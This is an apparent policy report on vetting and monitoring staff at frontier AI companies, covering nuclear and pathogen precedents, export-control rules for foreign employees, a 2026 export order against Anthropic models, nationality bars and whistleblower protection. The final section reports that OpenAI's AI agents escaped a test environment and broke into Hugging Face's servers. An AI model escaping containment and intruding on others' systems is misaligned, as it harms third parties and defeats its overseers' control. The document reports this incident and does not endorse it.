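The United States has long screened private and university employees who could cause a disaster, even when their work is unclassified. At commercial nuclear power plants, the company decides who may enter protected areas without an escort, using checks set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires the company to verify each person's identity and work history, examine their credit and character, and arrange a psychological assessment. A related rule lets the company use fingerprints to obtain FBI criminal records. After someone is approved, supervisors and colleagues must watch for worrying behaviour.

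Anyone the plant refuses can learn the reasons, supply more information and ask for an impartial internal review. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that unionised workers may also take a refusal to an arbitrator. The system is close to company vetting with government help, except that a plant can't opt out. Tens of thousands of people hold this kind of access at any time, and the number rises when contractors come in for refuelling shutdowns.

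Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, need US government approval for each person who will have access. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI checks each person against a list of legal bars, including serious criminal charges, unlawful drug use and links to terrorism. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses the person, who can appeal a refusal in writing. Approval lasts no more than three years, and roughly 10,000 people hold it.

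A records check has limits. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. The Army had trusted him with the bacterium for years. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the highest-risk agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable, before they gain access and while they keep it. This leaves the FBI to search records that a university cannot see and the university to judge behaviour that the FBI is unlikely to notice. An AI company and the government could split the work in the same way.

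Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government goes further and clears people itself. The act covers information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials, even if a private person creates it and the government doesn't own it. The Energy Department decides on most of these clearances, which cover on the order of 100,000 people, many of them employees of the contractors that run its laboratories. A person who is refused a clearance can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal to a panel.

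Under 10 CFR Part 11, the NRC can require clearances for private employees who control large amounts of weapons-usable nuclear material, whether or not they see classified information. Model weights resemble this material in that possession alone gives someone a dangerous capability. But Congress gave the NRC that power by statute, and no equivalent law covers weights. Nuclear material is also easier to track, because theft reduces the amount an inspector can measure, while copying model weights leaves the original file in place.

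British national security vetting also extends beyond people who read state secrets. The Counter-Terrorist Check, one of the lower levels, can cover someone who needs unescorted access to a commercial or industrial site at particular risk of attack. As in the United States, people need a sponsor and cannot apply for themselves. UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, does most of the checks, and either it or the sponsoring department makes the decision. The system handles well over 100,000 clearances a year.

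A British employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which advises the head of the department. Job applicants cannot use the panel, so if an AI company vetted mostly at hiring, most of the people it refused would have no independent appeal.

| Scheme | Who decides | Approximate number covered | Main appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
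| US nuclear power plants | The plant's operator, under NRC rules | Tens of thousands | Impartial internal review |
| Dangerous pathogens in the US | Health or agriculture department, after FBI checks | 10,000 | In writing to the department |
| Atomic Energy Act clearances | Mostly the Energy Department | 100,000 | Hearing, then appeal panel |
| UK national security vetting | The sponsoring department or UK Security Vetting | Over 100,000 clearances a year | Internal appeal, then independent panel for existing staff |

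American courts have accepted fairly broad checks on people who do unclassified work. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), scientists and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended questions asked of their references. The Supreme Court ruled against them without dissent. The ruling is weaker support for checks at a private AI company that does no federal work, because the scientists and engineers worked at a government-owned laboratory under a government contract.

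The precedents also come from workforces that are easier to define, since an official can list the people who enter a reactor's protected area or open a freezer of anthrax. A similar scheme would work much better for the small group who can copy a model's weights than for the many researchers who know a valuable training method.

Keeping the group small would also keep the government's workload manageable. Five companies like the invented one would together have 500 people in their top level, little more than one percent of the 43,000 clearance requests the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency expects each year. If the companies submitted all 20,000 of their staff, that would be nearly half. For the 500, a reasonable scheme would have the government search its records, let the company judge character and duties, and let an independent reviewer see any secret evidence behind a refusal.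 Congress would have to write that review into law, because NSPM-11 gives a rejected employee no enforceable rights.

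## Employees who are foreign nationals

An AI company that reserved its sensitive jobs for American citizens, as the government does with security clearances, would lose many of its researchers. It could instead bar citizens of a few countries, in practice mainly China, or consider people of any nationality and judge each by their ties and conduct.

### How many people a bar would affect

CSET found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security also cites a newer count by MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers come from. In 2024, 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. About 72 percent of those educated in China worked at American institutions.

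These figures show how much the field depends on people from abroad, but not how many people a bar on foreign nationals would exclude. CSET's 70 percent includes immigrants who have since become American citizens, as well as Americans who studied abroad. A first degree from Beijing doesn't establish someone's citizenship 15 years later. Both counts also cover universities, whose staff may differ from those of AI companies.

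The companies themselves publish very little about their foreign employees. Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, cites government data showing 219 approvals at Anthropic for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number excludes permanent residents, people on other visas and staff in overseas offices, and it is not broken down by nationality.

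### What export law requires

American law generally lets a company employ any foreign national who has permission to work, but export law limits what the company may share with that employee. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A release can occur in a conversation or when someone reads a file on a colleague's screen.

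Suppose Anna Zhou, the fictional researcher with family in Nanjing, has a colleague called Sun Hao, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Before Sun joins a project, the company must check whether it involves controlled technology, which excludes anything already published. It must then check whether Sun is a foreign person. He counts as one, but Zhou doesn't because she has become an American citizen. Permanent residence would also take Sun outside the rule, although it would not change his family or contacts.

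If exporting the technology to China requires a licence, the company must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for one to share it with a Chinese employee. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. BIS can approve the application with conditions. Until BIS decides, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

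Companies usually manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Under its plan, an AI company might block Sun's account from one project's files, log his prompts to internal models and train his manager on which subjects to avoid in meetings. The plan can limit the need for a licence to a few jobs, but it does not replace one. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked this way for decades.

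AI makes the first question harder, because a company can't list in advance everything a model might write. If Sun asks an unreleased model for help with a chemistry problem, the answer may be controlled technology. It may also fall under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data. The company may not know this until the answer appears.

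| | Export Administration Regulations | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | State |
| Main coverage | Civilian technology, including much that has military uses | Weapons and related technical data |
| Which nationality counts | The person's latest citizenship or permanent residence | Every citizenship the person holds or has held, and any permanent residence |
| Chinese nationals | The company can apply for a licence | Policy of denial |

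The third row matters for people who have moved more than once. If a researcher gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian and now works in California on a visa, the Commerce Department treats a release to them as an export to Canada. The State Department treats it as an export to China as well, and its policy is to refuse licences for China. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies may have to keep such employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain chemical and biological tests. They do not think companies have to shut them out of frontier models generally.

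ITAR nevertheless contains a precedent for judging people individually. Section 126.18 applies to foreign companies that lawfully receive American defence technology and employ people from third countries. A British manufacturer, for example, may want to show American drawings to an engineer who also holds another nationality. The engineer's nationality alone does not prohibit access. The manufacturer can rely on a clearance from its own government, or it can screen the engineer for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, business ties, a home or a salary there. Such contacts create a presumption of risk.

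An American AI company cannot use section 126.18 to give Sun technical data, because the exemption is for employees of foreign recipients. Khawam and Schnabel offer it as a model for company vetting. Its test suits that purpose well because it is based on a person's current ties to a country, which a birthplace or an old passport may not show.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either of the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the general public and had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group.

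The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. The order made no distinction between Chinese and Canadian engineers. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the New York Times had called it "unusually expansive" because it could also stop staff in allied countries from using the models. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

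Anthropic had no way to screen its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also warned Anthropic's customers about their own duties. For instance, a bank that had built Fable 5 into an internal tool could have made a deemed export each time a foreign contractor used it.

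The government's stated worry was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and had little to do with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The State of AI reports a different account by David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused.

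If the worry was a jailbreak, a rule about nationality looks like an odd remedy, since an American criminal could use the same technique. One explanation is the legal powers available to the government. Drawing on the technology publication The Information, the Chinese financial journalist 董 reports in *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* that the letter relied on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. That section lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence because an item might serve foreign military intelligence. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, called it a considerable leap to cut off all foreign nationals on this basis. He thought the government had to do so to get the result it wanted, which was for Anthropic to withdraw the models.

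Reactions still centred on the foreign staff. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that developing frontier models might become illegal if other companies faced the same rule, because so many foreigners work on them. According to 董, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company had "strongly" argued to the government that building AI requires top people from around the world. OpenAI's general counsel told them not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other laboratories, because of antitrust law. On 15 June a group of cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

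The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed export licences. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that his letter explicitly included deemed exports. In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed among other things to detect and address security risks proactively. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days.

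The order covered foreign employees along with hundreds of millions of other people, so it is weak evidence that the government considers them a danger in themselves. But officials had considered limiting foreign employees' access to frontier models while drafting the president's June executive order on AI, and dropped the idea after companies objected, according to Just Security's account of reporting by The Information. The letter of 30 June released two models from the order but set no general rule. A security chief therefore has to plan for a similar order on the next model, which means knowing in advance which employees count as foreign persons, what they work on and who could take over their work.

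### What two senators asked nine companies

Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had raised the question of Chinese staff six weeks earlier, when they wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab on 29 April 2026. The text published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains nine questions and a deadline of 26 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the deadline as 20 May.

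The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them have privileged access to model weights or closely related assets, and how these numbers have changed. They also asked which jobs, if any, the company considers too sensitive for a Chinese national. Other questions covered vetting in general, the total number of people with access to the weights, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft.

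Any replies have added little to public knowledge. In July, after the deadline, Khawam and Schnabel wrote that company-level figures on foreign researchers were not public. The question about reserved jobs is also awkward to answer, because a company that admits to a list of jobs closed to Chinese nationals gives a rejected engineer evidence for a lawsuit, but one without a list risks looking careless to Congress.

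The total number of people who can access the weights would be more useful to the senators than the number of Chinese nationals among them. If a company replied that 900 people of all nationalities can copy the weights, the senators would have found a serious weakness. They could not tell from a reply that it employs 300 Chinese nationals whether those people work on public websites or unreleased models.

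### The case for a bar

Supporters of restriction point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lyons told the Senate that Chinese citizens face prison if they refuse a government request. On this view, Sun could be a risk even if he is honest, because he may have to obey. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a similar argument in a March 2026 court filing against Anthropic. According to 董, Michael said the company's many foreign staff increased the risk from adversaries if those staff were subject to such laws. The Pentagon was defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

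The law is less precise than Lyons's summary suggests. It punishes obstruction of intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention in minor cases and criminal charges in serious ones, but does not make clear how this would apply to an engineer in California who ignores a request. The obligation also falls on Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so Zhou lost her Chinese citizenship when she became an American.

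Pressure on relatives is a stronger argument. A security officer can visit Sun's parents in Wuhan and frighten them without relying on that law. The senators cited an April 2025 report that found that Chinese authorities intimidate Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with family or money in China are especially exposed. Lyons adds that the authorities can use exit bans to stop a visiting researcher from leaving the country.

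China uses money as well as pressure to recruit people. The talent programmes Lyons describes offer bonuses large enough to tempt someone who feels no loyalty to the Chinese state. He adds that recruits often do not know who is behind an offer, since it may arrive as a conference invitation or a visiting post from an apparently normal institution.

A bar based on nationality is also easier to apply. Reading a passport takes a minute and gives the same result whoever reads it, whereas adjudicators can disagree about a weekly phone call to a brother in Nanjing. Individual assessment protects less than a crude rule if nobody has time to carry it out, and governments do not always supply enough staff. The Pentagon assesses academics who seek its research money by their outside funding and affiliations, and does not refuse them merely for writing a paper with a colleague in China. But Sternstein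 (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found only two staff overseeing the vetting of 27,000 awards. The Pentagon now plans to have computers do the screening.

### How much safety a bar would buy

Nationality is a poor proxy for the risks that worry supporters of a bar on foreign nationals. Zhou would pass a nationality test even though her mother and a brother are within reach of the Chinese state, while a Chinese citizen who left China as a child and has no relatives there would fail. The company could instead ask directly about relatives, money and travel, but it would then have to ask everyone.

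The benefit of barring Chinese nationals depends on how much more likely they are than their colleagues to be hostile insiders, which nobody has measured. Suppose that ten of the 100 people in the invented company's top-level posts are Chinese nationals, and that one of the 100 is a hostile insider. If each Chinese national is *r* times as likely as each of the other 90 to be that insider, barring Chinese nationals from these posts removes the insider with a probability of 10*r* / (10*r* + 90).

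| Relative likelihood (*r*) | Chance that the bar removes the insider | Loyal people excluded, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 53% | 9.5 |
| 50 | 85% | 9.2 |

If the risk is ten times as high, the bar would remove the insider about half the time, and the company would lose nine or ten loyal specialists. Some officials might accept that for the 100 people closest to the weights. Extending the bar to all 4,000 staff is much harder to defend. If they included 400 Chinese nationals and four hostile insiders, with the same tenfold risk, the company would dismiss 398 loyal people to remove about two of the four insiders.

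Even these figures make the bar look more effective than it would be, because they assume that a foreign intelligence service does not react. Once Chinese nationals can no longer reach the weights, Chinese intelligence has a strong reason to approach the people who can, and it has recruited Americans before. In 2019 courts sentenced three former US intelligence officers, Kevin Mallory, Ron Rockwell Hansen and Jerry Chun Shing Lee, to between 10 and 20 years in prison for crimes involving secrets and China. All three were American citizens, as their jobs required. Their cases therefore can't show that citizens are as risky as foreigners, but they show that a foreign service can still recruit people under a citizenship rule.

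Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, wanted companies to be freer to vet and monitor their staff intensively, while protecting what foreign nationals contribute to American AI. She asked for "a scalpel", meaning the ability to identify the particular people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets and to monitor those who do. She warned against "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". Her approach depends on accurate vetting. The check in the earlier example caught 80 percent of insiders and flagged about five innocent people among 100. It would do better than a bar on foreign nationals, assuming they pose ten times the risk, but no company has shown that its vetting works that well.

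### Discrimination law

An American company that bars foreign nationals on its own initiative takes a legal risk. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on discrimination by national origin does not in itself stop an employer from requiring American citizenship. A rule against Chinese citizens alone is easier to challenge, because a court may see it as discrimination by national origin. Extending the rule to Chinese-born Americans would carry a much greater legal risk.

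Most employers generally cannot reserve jobs for citizens, because the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, but export law does not require it, since it treats all these people like citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had placed unfair demands on non-citizen workers.

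When the Commerce Department directly orders a company not to make a release to foreign persons without a licence, the company has a legal reason to deny them access. Companies that want such a bar therefore have some reason to prefer that officials impose it. For the same reason, a company that restricts Sun's access should tie the restriction to a particular licence or finding, and keep a record of it.

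### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter technology theft and economic espionage linked to China. The department never published a full list of cases, so the best count comes from MIT Technology Review, which had found 77 cases with 148 individual defendants by December 2021. Only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

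The low conviction rate does not mean that the other three-quarters were innocent, because many cases were still open and some defendants were hackers or officials in China whom no American court could try. The initiative also had successes. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, received 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology, partly by inviting an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing. The engineer, who was born in China, worked with the FBI and the company to draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. This would not have been possible if the company had removed its Chinese-born engineers.

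The record with academics was much worse. Prosecutors accused many of them of hiding Chinese jobs or grants, often without alleging that they had passed on secrets. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after a year, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. Some prosecutions succeeded. Song Guo Zheng of Ohio State University, for example, pleaded guilty to lying about his research funding and received 37 months in prison. Sternstein's claim that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and dropped nearly all the charges therefore overstates the failure.

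Chen was an American citizen and Hu a Canadian one, although critics often cite the initiative as an argument against nationality bars. Investigators looked at outside jobs, foreign funding and honesty on forms, which are the same things an individual assessment covers. They went wrong by using unclear disclosure rules to trap researchers and treating ordinary academic contacts as evidence of disloyalty. A company that judges people by their ties instead of their nationality can make the same mistakes. To avoid them, it needs to ask precise questions, let the person explain the answers, and use an assessor who understands how researchers normally work.

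When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said a review had found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

### Researchers who leave

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer it. Many who had thought about leaving may also have stayed. The researchers used the addresses on published papers to track actual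 departures and found that scientists of Chinese descent left at a faster rate after 2018, but the pandemic and China's rising research budgets could explain part of the increase.

Students seem to have reacted too. Robert Flynn and colleagues, in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), compared career records before and after relations between the United States and China worsened in 2016. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did were 4 percent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so China did not necessarily gain the people the United States lost.

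Established AI researchers have mostly stayed. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. They stayed through the later years of the China Initiative, which suggests that fear alone does not drive out people with good jobs. But none of them had lost access to their own work because of their nationality. When Commerce Department controls cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from their work, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go back to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The controls ended too soon to test his prediction.

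Losing even one person can matter a great deal. Qian Xuesen came from China to study in the United States in 1935, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over an allegation that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him. They wanted to deport him as a communist but also feared he would take his knowledge to China, so they kept him under close restrictions for five years. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former under secretary of the Navy, called the expulsion the stupidest thing the United States ever did. Qian went on to lead the early development of China's ballistic missiles.

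Nobody ever proved that Qian was a spy. China had Soviet help with its first missiles and would probably have built them without him, though more slowly. He might have gone home in any case. Like the China Initiative, his case is of limited use as an argument about AI staff, because officials acted on an alleged political tie and not simply on his nationality. They had let him do secret work for years while he was a Chinese citizen. Their worst mistake was to end his American career on disputed evidence and then send him, with everything he knew, to the country they feared.

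### Outlawing the money

Lyons takes the Chinese threat as seriously as anyone in the debate, but he does not propose a nationality bar. He told the senators to target the party-state and not Chinese people, who he said were often its first victims. He would instead ban taking money from designated talent programmes, a rule he modelled on the American law against supporting terrorist groups. On the advice of the Director of National Intelligence, the government could also designate other organisations, such as businesses that also collect intelligence. The ban would cover anyone who knowingly took money or another material benefit, whatever their citizenship. Membership, contacts and speech would stay legal.

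Prosecutors would have to prove only that the organisation was on the list and that the defendant knowingly accepted the benefit, not that a secret was stolen or that the defendant meant to help a foreign government. Companies could also ask applicants a definite question.

Lyons's main example is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who received up to $50,000 a month from a Chinese university. Lieber was an American citizen with no Chinese ancestry, so neither a nationality bar nor a question about relatives would have singled him out. In 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to the government about his links with the university and a talent programme, but taking the money was not in itself a crime. Since 2022, federal law has barred members of certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded research, but that rule does not apply to an engineer at a private AI company.

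The proposal's effect depends heavily on the length of the list. If it is short, China can move its money through a new organisation with a different name. If it is long, it may catch researchers who accept an ordinary grant or a visiting professorship, and repeat the China Initiative's treatment of academics, with higher penalties. The word "knowingly" is important because, by Lyons's own account, recruits often don't know who is paying them. Courts would have to decide how much a researcher should have found out.

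A ban on payments also does nothing about requests backed by threats. Lyons wants researchers under pressure to be able to report it, cooperate and receive protection instead of prosecution, with immigration benefits for some who come forward. This would give Sun a reason to tell his employer the day after someone visited his parents. He would have a strong reason to keep quiet under a nationality bar, or if he expected his company to take away his access for speaking up.

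## Monitoring staff after hiring and protecting those who raise concerns

Companies need staff like Sun Hao to speak up when a foreign state approaches them, because most known insiders turned after joining, and continuous vetting finds only events that leave a record. The rest of the work after hiring is to limit what one person can do alone and to notice when something is wrong. However, managers can also use these controls to punish an employee simply for voicing criticism.

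### Limits on access, second approvals and logs

Under the need-to-know rule, a person sees material only if their current task requires it, however thoroughly the company has vetted them. Approval to work with one model's weights, for example, would not let an employee read the training methods for the next model. Removing access is harder, because people keep their old permissions when they change projects. If every permission has an expiry date, it lapses unless the person asks to keep it.

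OpenAI added such limits late. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that it had stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository was so dense that it may once have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights.

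A company can require two people to approve the few actions that could do the most damage, such as copying model weights or disabling a safeguard. One person requests the action, and the system carries it out only after the other has reviewed and approved it. The NSA announced such a rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges, took large numbers of its documents.

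At the invented company, a one in 1,000 risk for each of the 30 people who could move the weights gave about a 3 percent chance of an attempted theft each year. If a second person must approve each request and never makes a mistake, a thief needs an accomplice among the other 29, and the chance that at least two of the 30 are dishonest is about 0.04 percent. But real approvers get tired and trust their colleagues, and if they approve one request in five without reading it, the yearly risk of a successful theft is about 0.6 percent. The company can test its approvers' attention by sending them false requests.

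Logs are useful only if someone reads them, as Google discovered with Linwei Ding. Software can help by learning how each employee normally works and flagging anything unusual. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed such tools for nuclear sites in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*. They point out that because so few insider cases are known, developers have to test the tools with substitute measures, which may not predict how well the tools work in practice. They want the software only to support human decisions, because an innocent person can lose their reputation or job over a false alarm. They also want the people who use the software to be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood.

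The logs should also cover questions staff ask internal AI tools. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding the recording device had used one to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, an alert on searches for executives' travel plans might have led investigators to him sooner.

### Foreign contacts, travel and requests for help

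Americans who hold security clearances must get approval before private trips abroad. They must also report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer. An AI company could put similar duties into its contracts, but many of its staff have families abroad, and if they had to report every foreign contact, the security office would receive too many reports of weekly phone calls like Zhou's. The office would learn more if staff had to report only a short list of events, such as an offer of paid work from a foreign government, an official's questions about their job, or pressure on a relative.

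The filing in the recording case also alleges that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. A duty to report such offers would have covered this contact. Someone who means harm will not report an offer, but they will then have broken a rule, which a company can prove more easily than an intention to spy.

When employees travel, the company can lend them a laptop with nothing sensitive on it and give them a number to call if officials detain or question them. A record of the trip also helps afterwards. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China, and comparing the badge records with his declared travel would have exposed the deception.

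An employee in debt or under threat needs a reason to ask the company for help before an outsider exploits the problem. The company can pay for confidential financial advice and keep the adviser separate from the security office, so that asking about a loan does not start an investigation. Threats should go straight to the security office, which has to act on them quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a share listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. If Sun reported that someone had visited his parents, the company could move him to less sensitive work for a while on full pay and put him in touch with the FBI.

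Herbig and Wiskoff found personal crises in some spies' histories, which gives this approach some support. But their study did not measure how many people had a similar crisis and stayed loyal, or whether help from an employer would have changed anyone's mind.

### When someone leaves

When an employee resigns, the company should end any access that the handover does not require, collect their devices and search the logs. It also has to decide how far back to search. A search of the 90 days before Ding resigned would have found his last, small upload but missed the main ones, which had ended months earlier. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied material three days before he resigned, which almost any search would have covered. Searching a person's whole employment takes more work, but a company can manage it for the 100 or so people in its most sensitive posts.

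At the exit interview, the company could ask which personal accounts and storage devices the person has used for work, and ask them to show that the files are gone, instead of relying on signed statements like Ding's and Li's. The answers may be false, but the company can check them against the logs.

Exit agreements can also silence people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares when he left in 2024, because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. Such a promise protects only the company's reputation, unlike a promise to keep training methods secret, which protects it from theft.

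### What companies do now and what it costs

OpenAI has been closing off parts of its offices. After DeepSeek released a competing model, OpenAI moved some technology to offline systems, introduced fingerprint scans and blocked external network connections unless someone approved them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. While OpenAI was developing o1, only approved staff could discuss it in shared areas. By November 2026 the company also had turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

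The companies have also hired people who used to do this work for the government. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

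Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service recruits people, but they learned their methods in agencies where discussing work with an outsider is usually forbidden and may be a crime. Some safety researchers at AI companies discuss their work with outsiders as part of their jobs.

Employees and executives disagree about how much speed a company should give up for security. AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI staff who warned of weak security concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source. That is a lot of labour, but it doesn't show how much the research slowed, and no AI company appears to have published a measure of that.

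The closest measurement of how vetting and monitoring affect research comes from work on dangerous pathogens, after Congress tightened the rules on who could handle them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Beatrice Dias and colleagues, 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola. The field grew after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before. Vetting and monitoring account for an unknown part of that increase, because the rules also required locks, inspections and paperwork, and a sudden rise in funding may itself have raised the cost per paper. An AI company could measure the burden on its own research more directly by recording how long researchers wait for each approval.

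### When a critic looks like a spy

An employee gathering evidence of a danger may open files outside their own project, copy documents and contact outsiders, just as an employee planning to steal secrets might. Logs record the same events in both cases, so an investigator has to work out the employee's motive. Managers whom the employee is criticising have a reason to assume that the motive is theft.

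The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI began with a security failure at the company. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

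On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. A week later the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

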